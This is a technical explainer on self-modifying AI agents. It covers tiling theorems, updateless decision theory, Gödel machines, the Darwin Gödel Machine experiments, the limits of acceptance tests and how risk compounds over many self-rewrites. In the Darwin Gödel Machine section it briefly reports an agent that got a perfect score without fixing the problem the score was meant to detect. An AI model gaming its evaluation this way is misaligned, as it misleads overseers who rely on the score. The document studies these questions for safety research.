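"Logical Induction" describes its algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm finds its prices by brute-force search, uses its computing time inefficiently and has poor bounds on how fast its beliefs improve. It also doesn't choose which questions to think about, so an agent can't direct it to the statement its decision depends on. An agent deciding on day 1,000 whether to rely on its credences of day 2,000 can't learn from the theorem whether day 1,000 is late enough for the guarantee to hold.

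## When does an agent that maximises expected utility leave itself unmodified?

A logical inductor can come to trust its future beliefs, but an agent whose future beliefs are accurate may still make choices it wouldn't approve of now. Its goals may change. Even if they don't, it may learn something that leads it to a choice it would now like to rule out.

Whether an agent wants to change its own goals depends on which goals it uses to judge the change. Suppose the agent with the registers could rewrite its payoffs so that it gained 20 for leaving both registers at zero. If it judged each future by the goals it would have in that future, it would make the change. If it used its present goals, that future would be worth nothing to it, because both registers would still be at zero. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter (2016), who concluded that self-modification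 is harmless when an agent evaluates futures with its current utility function, the rule that gives each outcome its value.

An agent whose goals never change can still have reason to modify itself. In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a being that can perfectly predict the agent's behaviour tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the being asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the being pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. Before the toss, being disposed to pay has an expected value of $45, which is half of $100 minus half of $10. After heads, an agent that updates in the usual way refuses, because paying would only lose it $10. It has no false beliefs at any point, yet before the toss it would have wanted to turn itself into an agent that pays.

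### Trust as having no wish to interfere

Demski and colleagues therefore divide an agent into moments, each of which makes a single decision, and define trust between them. One moment trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other, it does not prefer to. Trust depends on which modifications are available, since an agent that could change only the colour of its casing would trust almost any later self. A set of properties tiles if earlier moments trust later ones even when the available modifications could remove those properties.

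An agent that is indifferent between modifying itself and staying the same counts as trusting its later self, although it might still modify itself if it breaks ties that way. The theorems below rule out only the case where the agent strictly prefers to modify itself.

The two moments can also belong to different agents, such as a person and an AI system. *Abram Demski*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS, describes self-trust as the simpler case that Demski starts with, though already a difficult one. The Löbian obstacle doesn't stop the agents in these theorems, because they don't need proofs to act.

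### Choosing a whole policy at once

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. An updateless agent uses its prior, without updating it, to choose the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In counterfactual mugging, it hands over the $10.

In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility and follows it. A policy is a table that lists an action for every observation the agent might make. Some of these actions may be self-modifications that overwrite other entries in the table.

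The theorem for this version needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, which is that the value of a policy depends only on the agent's outward behaviour once all the modifications have taken effect. For example, a world that fined agents for being written in C++ would violate this assumption.

For any policy that includes a self-modification, a second policy can produce the same behaviour by listing the new actions from the start and replacing the modification with a sham. For example, a robot that would have rewired itself with a soldering iron only pretends to solder. By Policy Fairness, the two policies are equally good. So no self-modifying policy is strictly better than every policy without self-modification.

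Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every choice, leaving the agent no later decision to trust. They also think it unrealistic, since a powerful agent can't work out its response to every possible observation in advance. The theorem therefore doesn't meet the Vingean principle.

### Choosing one action at a time

Dai's earlier version, UDT 1.0, waits for an observation and then chooses only its response to that observation. It still evaluates actions with its prior, but it may be unsure what it will do in other situations.

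This uncertainty can stop the agent from coordinating with itself. Suppose it must choose twice between a red button and a green one, and forgets the first choice before making the second. It wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 90 per cent sure that it will press red the second time, whatever it does now, then pressing red now is worth $4.50 and pressing green is worth $1. Pressing green and modifying itself to press green again is worth $10, so UDT 1.0 doesn't always leave itself unmodified.

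Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases with an assumption called Policy Coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, then each action in that policy must also look at least as good as the agent's actual action in the same situation. Suppose the agent strictly preferred a self-modifying action. By Policy Fairness, there is an equally good policy that does not include the modification. By Policy Coordination, that policy's action would look at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference.

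They reject this as an explanation of trust too. The agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good. In their third theorem, they try to derive trust from the agent's reasoning about how it makes decisions.

### The third theorem, line by line

The theorem covers only modifications that change the agent's response to one other observation. The new response must be an ordinary action, so that one modification can't set off another. The paper calls this Limited Self-Modification.

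Let *m* be an action of this kind, available now, which forces the agent to do *b* later. Let V(*a*) be the expected utility of doing *a* now, and V(*a*, *b*) the expected utility of doing *a* now and *b* later, both calculated from the agent's prior. In lines 2 to 6, "best" means the highest value the agent can get by choosing *a* from the ordinary actions.

1. V(*m*) = V(*m′*, *b*), where *m′* is the sham version of *m*. Fine-Grained Fairness states that forcing oneself to do *b* is worth exactly as much as performing the sham and doing *b* anyway.
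2. V(*m′*, *b*) ≤ the best V(*a*, *b*). The sham is an ordinary action, so the best ordinary action is at least as good.
3. The best V(*a*, *b*) ≤ the value of the best pair. The agent may now vary the later action too, and having more options can't lower the maximum.
4. The value of the best pair ≤ the best V(*a*, J), where J stands for "whichever later action belongs to the best pair". This is the assumption of Faith in Joint Argmax ("argmax" means the option with the highest value). The agent needn't know which action J is. But it must expect J to do at least as well as the later action in the best pair when it considers that action by name.
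5. The best V(*a*, J) = the best V(*a*, S), where S stands for "whichever later action looks best on its own". By Action Coordination, the agent is certain that J and S are the same action. The two buttons violate this, because green belongs to the best pair while red looks best on its own.
6. The best V(*a*, S) = the best V(*a*). By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent is certain that it will do S, because UDT 1.0 always takes the action that looks best on its own. Supposing something it is already certain of makes no difference to its expectations.

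The modification is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action. Lines 5 and 6 satisfy the Vingean principle because the agent reasons from its decision rule without predicting which action the rule will select.

### Nine against ten

Line 4 is much harder to justify. Suppose the agent will later choose between two options, one worth 10 by its prior and the other worth 0. It is 90 per cent sure that its later calculation will select the better one. For now, it can either take its one ordinary action, which leaves the choice open, or make its one modification, which forces the better option.

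Leaving the choice open is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and forcing the better option is worth 10, so the agent modifies itself. It knows its decision rule and has no coordination problem. Only Faith in Joint Argmax fails, because the best pair of actions is worth 10, but the same pair is worth 9 when the later action is described only as the one a calculation ranks highest.

An agent that values the options at 10 and 0 can still be unsure which one it will choose, because it may not know what its own calculation of those values will return. Lines 4 and 5 both contain expectations about expectations, and Demski and colleagues concede that their proof doesn't explain how an agent can have them. They suggest using the reflective probability assignments of Christiano and colleagues, though no computer can carry out this solution. An agent with these assignments would know its expectations to within any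 margin, at least for actions to which it gives positive credence, so it would be certain that the first option scores higher. It could still be unsure which of two nearly equal options scores higher, but choosing the wrong one would lose it little expected utility.

Demski and colleagues compare Faith in Joint Argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The agent doesn't have to know its later action, but its estimate of that action's value must be either as accurate as if it did or too high.

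The words "or too high" matter because the theorem concerns what the agent prefers and does not require its confidence to be justified. If the later calculation were no better than a coin toss, the choice would be worth 5 on average, but an agent certain of getting 10 would still satisfy the assumption and leave itself unmodified.

Suppose, in a variation on the example, that the agent doesn't know which option is worth 10. It has credence *c*, which is at least 1/2, that it is the first option, and credence *r* that its later calculation will find the right one. Forcing the first option is worth 10*c* and leaving the choice open is worth 10*r*, so the agent leaves itself unmodified when *r* is at least *c*. Faith in the later calculation requires the same condition in this case, so much of the trust in the theorem's conclusion is already in its assumption. The rest of the proof extends that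 trust from the best pair to the separate choices that UDT 1.0 makes.

In the variation, the agent also has an ordinary reason to postpone a decision, because it expects to work out the answer in the meantime. If *c* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.9, forcing an option is worth 5 and waiting is worth 9. This reason can't apply to UDT 1.0, because it will make its later choice with the same prior it uses now, so both options will still be worth 5.

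### Which modifications are allowed

Limited Self-Modification excludes most of the changes that make self-modification worth studying. The agent with the registers wants to build a successor that will make many decisions, but the theorem covers only a change to one response. Every modification must also be certain to work, and what it changes can't depend on the agent's current policy.

Demski and colleagues expect that others can relax these limits considerably, but not remove them for an agent that learns. Such an agent finds out whether a modification was good by observing the results. If the modification alters infinitely many responses, the agent will not have seen all the results at any finite time.

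*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) derives a different limit from machine learning theory. A learner that chooses among a limited family of predictors can expect good results on its training data to carry over to new data, given enough examples. A learner that can also rewrite itself keeps this guarantee only if the whole family of predictors it could reach through its modifications is limited too. Otherwise, an agent that keeps whichever change scores best on the evidence so far may be fitting accidents in that evidence. An agent could trust its later self in Demski's sense and still make this mistake, because the tiling theorem takes the agent's expectations as given.

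### An agent that has not finished thinking

Demski and colleagues use logical inductors to replace the fixed prior with beliefs that improve through computation. But an agent that stuck to the commitments it would have made on day 1 would be acting on a logical inductor's early probabilities, which are arbitrary. Demski and colleagues want an updateless agent that acts as though it had updated whenever that helps.

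Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a second counterfactual mugging, in which the coin has an unknown bias and the agent sees some practice tosses. In one version, if the coin lands tails, the predictor considers only what the agent would have done after seeing the same tosses. The agent should then estimate the bias from the tosses and pay if the chance of heads is below 10/11, where the expected gain and loss are equal. In the other version, the predictor averages over every series of practice tosses the agent might have seen, so the agent should pay regardless of which tosses it saw. UDT 1.1 gives the right answer in both versions because it ignores evidence only when the predictor does. They want an agent to treat the results of computation in the same way, but they don't yet know how to achieve this.

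One difficulty is that updateless decision theory needs a set of possible observations, and thinking doesn't provide an obvious one. One proposal is to treat the agent's complete list of prices as its observation. But a statement that sets out every price on a given day is far longer than any statement the inductor has priced by then, so the inductor has no meaningful credence in it.

Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian logical induction addresses this problem. It starts with a logical inductor whose prices already obey the basic rules of probability each day. Apart from some rounding, it keeps the prices of "small" statements, the ones that traders deal in. It then sets new prices for "large" statements, including those that describe whole price lists. The logical induction guarantees don't depend on those prices, so Eisenstat can choose them to satisfy two conditions:

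- Given that tomorrow's price list is Q, today's credence in φ is the price of φ in Q.
- Today's price of φ is the average of its prices in all the possible lists for tomorrow, weighted by today's credence in each list.

When the new prices arrive, the inductor can treat the change as ordinary conditionalization on the fact that this list of prices was the right one. Facts of this kind then serve as the observations in updateless decision theory (UDT).

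The first condition is van Fraassen's Reflection applied to a whole price list. Eisenstat imposes this trust in tomorrow's prices, whereas the self-trust theorem is proved. The conditions are also too weak, because an inductor can meet both by being certain that tomorrow's list will be the same as today's. It would then have given probability zero to any change of price, even though its prices for small statements may show that it expects changes.

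Demski and colleagues suggest two further requirements. The expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values, and an inductor that believes a general statement should believe each instance of it at least as strongly, even when the instance is large. They conjecture that some version of these conditions will allow a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 with limited computation, and describe the results they hope for as "more realistic (if still woefully unrealistic)".

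### Allowing the later choice to fall short

The earlier theorems set self-modifying actions apart and assumed they always worked. Demski has since relaxed this treatment in a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, where the agent gives every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. Demski, who describes the paper in *understanding trust project update* (January 2026), considers the change an incremental improvement.

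An unsigned manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, addresses line 4. It shows no sign of peer review, so its longer proofs need independent checking, but its first step is easy to follow. Suppose that, by the agent's estimate, the later choice may fall short of the best value by up to ε. Nothing else in the chain of inequalities changes, so a modification can be worth at most ε more than the best ordinary action. In the example with 9 and 10, ε is 1, and the agent gains exactly 1 by modifying itself.

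The manuscript then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns what each pair of actions is worth. It argues that, under certain conditions, the average advantage of modification approaches zero. The average can do so even if the agent occasionally makes large errors. An agent that lost 10 on rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, up to round 1,000,000, would have lost an average of only 0.00007 per round over those million rounds.

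One condition is that the agent's choice in one situation provides no evidence about its choice in another. The manuscript gives an example in which the agent picks the worse of two actions when this condition fails. Suppose one action now is worth 0.9 if the agent later makes the good choice and 0.2 if it makes the bad one, while another action is worth 0.8 or 0.1 respectively. The first action is better whichever choice the agent makes later. But if taking the first is evidence that the agent will make the bad choice, and taking the second is evidence that it will make the good one, the agent compares 0.2 with 0.8 and picks the second.

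The manuscript avoids the need for this condition by having the agent commit to trying every pair of actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, an earlier attempt at a tiling proof, notes that its argument fails if the later self sometimes explores, because the later self's action may then not be the best one. In the manuscript, exploration becomes rare enough that the losses from it disappear from the average. The manuscript acknowledges that an agent with only one decision to make can't use this method. For the agent with the registers, exploring would also mean writing wrong pairs and losing 1,000 each time.

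## How do self-modifying systems check their changes, and what do the checks guarantee?

The theorems about whether an agent would choose to modify itself take the agent's expectations as given. A system that actually rewrites its own program needs an acceptance test, a procedure for deciding whether to adopt a proposed change. The test can require a proof that the change is good, or it can run the new version and measure how well it does.

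### Rewriting only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design that requires a proof before the machine changes itself. A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other, the proof searcher, looks for a better version of the whole machine. The machine receives rewards as it runs, and its utility at any moment is the total reward it can expect from then until the end of its life.

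The proof searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a replacement program and a proof. It keeps going until it proves a "target theorem" of this form:

*At time t, the utility of switching to the replacement program is greater than the utility of carrying on with the current one.*

The machine then runs the replacement program, which may overwrite almost anything in memory, including the proof searcher. The theorem includes a time *t* because the machine's state changes while it searches. Before switching, the machine must therefore confirm that *t* has not passed.

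The searcher builds its proofs from a few fixed instructions, such as "add this axiom" and "apply this rule to these two lines". These instructions allow only correct steps, so the machine needs no separate proof checker. Another instruction reads part of the memory and adds a theorem stating what it contains. The machine can therefore determine a program's output by running it, without deriving the output from the axioms.

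The searcher looks for proofs by running every possible proof-writing program, giving shorter programs more time. If the programming language has 10 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about 1/10²⁰ of the time. The search therefore takes at most a constant multiple of the time the best proof-writing program would need, but the constant can be 10²⁰. Schmidhuber hopes the machine will reduce this constant by rewriting the searcher.

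He calls each rewrite globally optimal because the target theorem compares switching to it with carrying on with the current program, which includes continuing the search. The utility of carrying on therefore takes account of any better rewrite that the machine would find later. Suppose the machine has found a rewrite with a utility of 10, and would find one with a utility of 15 if it searched a little longer, but the extra search would reduce utility by 1. Carrying on then has a utility of 14, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false. A machine with true axioms will not prove it, and will keep searching. The result is optimal only relative to the machine's axioms, utility function and initial searcher, so the comparison leaves out any better rewrite that the searcher would never find.

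### What the proof takes for granted

The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its initial program, the rewards, the utility function and whatever its designers know about the environment, and they include ordinary arithmetic and probability theory. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that these axioms are consistent, but consistency isn't enough to guarantee its conclusion. The waterfall's systems are consistent, yet they prove that ZFC is inconsistent. A consistent system could likewise prove that a rewrite will eventually earn a large reward when it never will. The machine avoids such errors only if the target theorems it proves are true.

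The axioms must also be true of the physical machine. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, a counter in the processor goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps elsewhere. If a fault makes the counter skip, a valid proof can lead the machine to make a rewrite that fails. Because the axioms include the utility function, a machine with a badly chosen utility function could correctly prove that a harmful rewrite increases its utility.

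Some target theorems are easy to prove. Schmidhuber imagines a machine in a world where repeatedly pressing a lever earns the maximum reward. The machine's initial program begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. A short proof shows that the machine should stop setting up and press the lever. The proof doesn't depend on what further searching would find, because nothing could earn more than the lever.

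In other environments, the machine may never prove a target theorem. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, and argues that people could do little with such improvements either. But programmers adopt most changes after testing them, without proof.

### When the new program also acts on proofs

The lever example avoids a difficulty that arises when the value of a rewrite depends on later rewrites. Suppose the machine's axioms form a system A, and the replacement program has a new proof searcher that also uses A. The machine is then in the same position as the parent with the registers. It can prove that the new program will rewrite itself only after A has proved that the rewrite would increase utility, but by Löb's theorem it can't conclude in general that those rewrites would increase utility.

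Schmidhuber writes that a proof of a target theorem also proves that the rewrite is good for all the later rewrites it affects. This doesn't show that A contains such a proof. He suggests, for example, that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the small amount of time the change takes. But a faster searcher helps mainly by finding good rewrites sooner. If A were inconsistent, the searcher could find bad rewrites sooner, and A can't prove its own consistency.

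Some rewrites that keep the proof searcher avoid the obstacle. The machine can compare the old and new programs without knowing whether their later rewrites are good if both would make the same later rewrites at the same times, and the new program would differ only in earning some extra reward in the meantime.

### Proofs that a change breaks nothing

Proving that a change is an improvement is difficult, so Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that changes carry proofs of more limited properties. In programming, "reflection" is a program's ability to inspect and modify itself, which makes programs hard to reason about. For example, replacing 1 + 1 with 2 normally makes no difference, but it might if another part of the program reads the code.

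In Amin's scheme, a person, a search program or a language model proposes a change and supplies evidence for it. A small trusted program called the gate checks the evidence. Nobody has to trust the proposer, so a language model can write both the change and its proof.

Her main example is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. The interpreter at level 1 runs the user's program, the interpreter at level 2 runs the one at level 1, and so on. Level 1 keeps its rule for evaluating expressions such as (+ 1 2) as ordinary data, so the user's program can request a replacement. The gate accepts a replacement only if it comes with a Lean proof that the new rule is a conservative extension, meaning roughly that whatever worked before still gives the same result.

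One accepted change gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to the product 24, while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would then evaluate to 6 and no valid proof could exist. An extension of an extension is also an extension of the original, so the guarantee holds after any number of accepted changes.

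The guarantee does not imply that a change is useful. Like the theorem prover Milawa, the system avoids the problem posed by Löb's theorem by preserving a fixed standard. Its users have to trust Lean's proof checker. A program can also propose changes to the gate, which the gate one level up then checks. Amin leaves open what this repeated reflection requires in proof theory.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

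Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used experiments instead of proofs to check changes. They argue that in practice nobody can prove whether most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, a new tool might help an agent built on one language model but confuse an agent built on another.

Their system consists of coding agents, each of which is a language model together with the Python code that gives it tools and instructions. The model stays fixed while the agents rewrite the code around it. The first agent can only run commands and view or overwrite whole files. In each of 80 rounds:

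1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, studies records of the parent's failures and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming problems and, if it passes this stage, more of them, up to a total of 50 or 60 depending on the benchmark. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents then attempt another 140.
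5. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The last step does not require the new agent to be better than its parent. The scores mainly affect which agents become parents. By the published formula, the system is about ten times as likely to pick an agent that solves 50 per cent of the problems as one that solves 20 per cent, if neither has produced a working child. Once the better agent has nine working children and the other still has none, the better agent has almost no advantage. The search can therefore pass through poor versions on the way to good ones. The lineage of the best agent on the first benchmark includes two drops in score.

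That benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from Python software projects. The first agent solved 20.0 per cent of the test problems, and the best agent solved 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves tools for replacing single passages in a file, and had learned to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best.

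Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the system with one part removed. On SWE-bench Verified, the system scored only 23.0 per cent when it kept no archive and always modified the latest working agent, and 39.7 per cent when it always modified the highest-scoring agent. It scored 39.0 per cent when the first agent made all the modifications, so that improvements in later agents could not lead to better modifications. This last version gained 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so most of the gain did not require self-improvement in the stricter sense.

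### How much the scores establish

Some of the gains carried over to new conditions. When Zhang and colleagues gave the best SWE-bench agent a different model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 19.0 per cent for the first agent with the same model. On Polyglot, where the agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, the best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9 per cent, compared with 14.2 per cent for the first agent. But the agent that developed on Polyglot raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score there only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent.

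Other results suggest that the scores used in the search overstated how good its best agents were. The score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent, a gain of 24 points, on the small set of Polyglot problems used during the search, but the gain on the full benchmark was 16.5 points. The first agent scored about the same on both, so the small set was not simply easier. The search probably selected an agent that happened to do well on those particular problems. A score of 38 per cent on 50 problems has a typical error of about 7 percentage points from chance alone.

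An OpenAI audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026 and covered on Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also found faulty tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems it examined, all of which models often failed. An acceptance test based on this benchmark could therefore reward memorised answers and penalise correct work. The audit casts more doubt on the scores than on comparisons between two agents that use the same model.

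The search can also exploit a faulty measure. In a separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues, one agent got a perfect score without fixing the problem that the score was supposed to detect.

### From estimates to statistical tests

Related systems differ in how they judge agents and in what the agents may modify. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by estimating how productive its whole line of descendants will be (*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, 2026). According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reports that the Red Queen Gödel Machine develops its evaluators along with its agents.

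A designer who wants to limit the risk of accepting a useless change needs more than an estimate of quality, and could use a statistical test. Suppose the old and new agents attempt the same fresh problems, and there are 20 problems that only one of them solves. If the two agents were equally good, the new one would solve 15 or more of those 20 with a probability of about 2 per cent. If it solved 15, a test that allows a 5 per cent risk of accepting a useless change would therefore accept the new agent, but a test that allows 1 per cent would not. To limit the risk over a whole series of changes, the designer has to set a total risk and divide it among all the tests.

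Such a test needs new problems, because agents that have adapted to old problems may do well on them without being better in general. Passing it gives assurance only about problems like those it samples and about what the score measures.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and ranked the signals that self-improving systems use, from formal verifiers at the top to a model's self-assessment at the bottom. They found that systems with stronger signals tend to improve more. But even the best signal must come from a procedure that finishes, which limits what any acceptance test can achieve.

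### No test approves exactly the improvements

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic acceptance test can approve all improvements and nothing else. The proof treats agents as programs. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise, including when it runs forever. A new program is an improvement if it scores higher than the old one.

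An acceptance test takes the code of both programs, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects the new one. It is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. Suppose some test is both. Let the old program be one that outputs 0, so its score is 0, and let the new program Q do the following:

1. Run the acceptance test on the old program and Q itself.
2. If the test accepts Q, output 0.
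3. If the test rejects Q, output 1.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem lets Q refer to its own code, much as Gödel's construction lets a sentence refer to itself. Since the test always finishes, so does Q. If the test accepts Q, then Q scores 0 and is no improvement, so the test is not sound. If the test rejects Q, then Q scores 1 and is an improvement, so the test is not complete. Therefore, no such test can be both sound and complete.

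The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some programs can score higher than others. An example is a benchmark score that ignores how long the program takes to answer. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no algorithm can decide every case of a non-trivial question about what programs compute. Their proof adds an explicit program that defeats the test by running it.

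Even a weaker requirement is impossible to meet: no search procedure can take the code of any program that generates proposals and always return at least one improvement when the generator offers any. Moser and colleagues construct a generator whose first proposal is a program Q and whose other proposals are all copies of the old program. Q runs the search procedure on this generator and outputs 0 if the procedure picks Q, and 1 if it doesn't. If the procedure picks Q, then Q is no better than the old program. If it doesn't, then Q is an improvement and the procedure has missed it, because the other proposals are only copies.

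### Why flipping coins does not help

An acceptance test could decide partly at random, so that Q could not predict the result. Suppose the test always finishes, accepts every improvement with probability at least 2/3, and accepts any other program with probability at most 1/3.

An ordinary program could then follow every possible sequence of coin flips. There are only finitely many, because each sequence ends after finitely many flips and each flip has two outcomes. The program could add up the probabilities of the sequences that end in acceptance, and accept if the total is at least 1/2. It would then always be right without using randomness, which the first theorem rules out.

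The statistical test of two coding agents is consistent with this result. Its 5 per cent limit applies only to false acceptances, so it may reject many real improvements. It also measures the agents' success at solving problems within a time limit.

Keeping the test's code secret doesn't restore the guarantee either. Secrecy may prevent someone from writing Q, but Q still exists, and a proposer can learn to predict the test from its past decisions. The theorems don't apply to a test that consults a person, because it is no longer purely a computation, so whether a person would do better remains open.

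### What limits on time make possible

The impossibility disappears if the score depends only on what a program does within a fixed number of steps. Suppose a program now scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within *T* steps, and the generator makes at most *B* proposals, with a time limit for each. A search procedure can then run the old program and every proposal for *T* steps and return the first proposal with a higher score. The search always finishes, returns only improvements in this bounded score, and finds one if the generator produces any within its limits.

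Q no longer defeats the procedure. The procedure spends up to *T* steps on each program it tests, so Q would need more than *T* steps to run the whole procedure inside itself. Q therefore runs out of time and scores 0, whatever it would have done later. The time limit can also depend on the program being tested, as long as the procedure can calculate the limit in advance.

Testing an agent that interacts with an environment requires more than a time limit. Moser and colleagues also assume finitely many actions and observations, a limited number of interactions, and rewards and probabilities that a program can calculate as exact fractions. A test can then work through every possible history and calculate the agent's expected reward. If the test can only approximate the rewards, it may be unable to decide whether two agents have exactly equal expected rewards, but it can still accept a new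 agent whose advantage clearly exceeds some margin.

### A rising score and a falling one

A correct test of the bounded score can still approve a series of changes that make the agent worse. Moser and colleagues prove this with an agent that can answer each problem correctly within the time limit, answer it correctly after the limit, or get it wrong. The bounded score counts only correct answers given within the limit, while the true score also counts late ones.

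Suppose there are six problems. At first the agent solves all of them slowly. Each change makes one slow answer quick and turns another slow answer into a wrong one:

| Changes accepted | Quick | Slow | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The test measures the bounded score correctly and accepts every change. None of the programs runs the test or manipulates its result. The losses occur in answers that arrive after the time limit.

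The example is artificial, but a designer who rewards speed could easily cause a similar trade-off. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss if the limit let the slow answers finish. They leave open how far the true score could fall if the proposals adapted to the schedule of these longer tests.

### Undecidability and Löb's theorem

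Löb's theorem and the undecidability of improvement both involve self-reference, but they limit different things. Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, though a stronger system may prove the missing statement, as T+1 does for T. The undecidability theorem of Moser and colleagues applies to every procedure that always finishes, whatever axioms it uses, so adding axioms does not help. But it rules out only a test that is right about all pairs of programs, so a test can still be right about any particular pair.

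A test can be sound even if it rejects some real improvements. A test that rejects everything is sound but useless. A more useful test accepts a change only if a sound system proves that the change is an improvement. The Gödel machine has a test of this kind if its axioms are true. Such a test must miss infinitely many improvements, even with unlimited time to search for proofs. To show that a new program improves on an old one that scores 0, the test has to establish that the old program never outputs 1. If the old program runs forever, running it for a finite time can't establish this, and no sound system proves every true statement of this kind.

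A test that accepts only changes with proofs in a sound system T never approves a bad change, but an agent that reasons in T cannot prove this, because the claim would imply that T is consistent, which T cannot prove. The agent may therefore be unable to approve a successor that relies on the test, even though the test is sound. Löb's theorem does not prevent the agent from approving a successor that uses the bounded test. That test runs the programs and compares their scores, so the agent can prove that it accepts only improvements in the bounded score. For the same reason, the parent with the registers could approve a successor that checked its two numbers before writing them.

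## Is proof needed, or is well-founded confidence enough?

An agent that changes itself only once can accept a small risk. The agent with the registers needs a credence of about 0.98 in its successor before it hands over. If the task passes through ten successors, and a mistake at any handover leads to a wrong setting, each handover must succeed with a probability of about 0.998. With a thousand successors, that probability rises to 0.99998.

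The main argument for wanting proof is that an AI system might rewrite itself billions of times, and would probably keep its goals throughout only if the risk at each rewrite was tiny. A risk below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough for a 99 per cent chance of success. Fallenstein gave this argument in *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2013), after Muehlhauser asked why MIRI used mathematical logic to study self-modification when practical AI systems would have to reason with probabilities.

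### How small risks add up

Suppose each change has the same probability *q* of going wrong, independently of the others. The probability of at least one failure in *n* changes is then 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The table gives this probability for a million changes and shows how much it depends on the assumptions.

| Risk at each change | Chance of at least one lasting failure |
|---|---|
| One in a million, independent | 63% |
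| One in a billion, independent | 0.1% |
| One in a million at first, then half as much each time | Under 0.0002% |
| One in a million, from a single flaw that would spoil every change | 0.0001% |
| One in a million, independent, with 99.9% of failures caught and reversed | 0.1% |

If the risk halves with each change, the total stays below twice the first risk. An agent that starts with a 1 per cent risk has less than a 2 per cent chance of ever failing. But the risk has to fall quickly. If it is 1 per cent at the first change, a half of 1 per cent at the second, a third at the third and so on, the chance of failure reaches about 13 per cent after a million changes and eventually approaches certainty. A smarter successor may check its changes better, but it may also attempt more ambitious ones, so the risk may not fall at all.

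Risk also doesn't build up over many changes if they all share one possible cause of failure. Suppose the agent uses one checker for every change, and the only danger is that the checker has a flaw. A million changes are then no riskier than one. But if the chance of a flaw is 5 per cent, the agent faces a 5 per cent risk from the first change.

An agent can reverse a failure only if it notices the failure and is still willing to undo it. Fallenstein expected an AI system to recover from mistakes in its image-processing code, for example, but not from mistakes in the code that checks whether later rewrites keep the same goals. After such a mistake, the system would be using the faulty code to check those rewrites.

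### What a proof removes and what it leaves

Proof can replace many independent risks with one shared risk. Suppose an agent adopts a change only if it has a machine-checked proof that the change is safe, and every proof uses the same axioms. If the axioms are true, the checker works and the description of the machine is accurate, then all the proved conclusions are true, however many there are. The risk that any adopted change is unsafe therefore can't exceed the probability that at least one of these conditions fails.

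That probability may still be large. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the designers specified the wrong goal, a proof that every successor will pursue the specified goal does not reduce that chance. Cutting the other risks from one in a billion per change to one in a trillion would then make little difference to the total risk.

A proof also can't rule out hardware faults. Fallenstein acknowledged that a cosmic ray could hit a transistor. He suggested proving how the program would behave on an ideal computer, then using error correction to make the real one almost as dependable. For example, the machine could run each computation three times and take the majority result. If each run goes wrong independently one time in a million, two or more go wrong about three times in a trillion. But this doesn't help with a design fault, which would affect all three runs.

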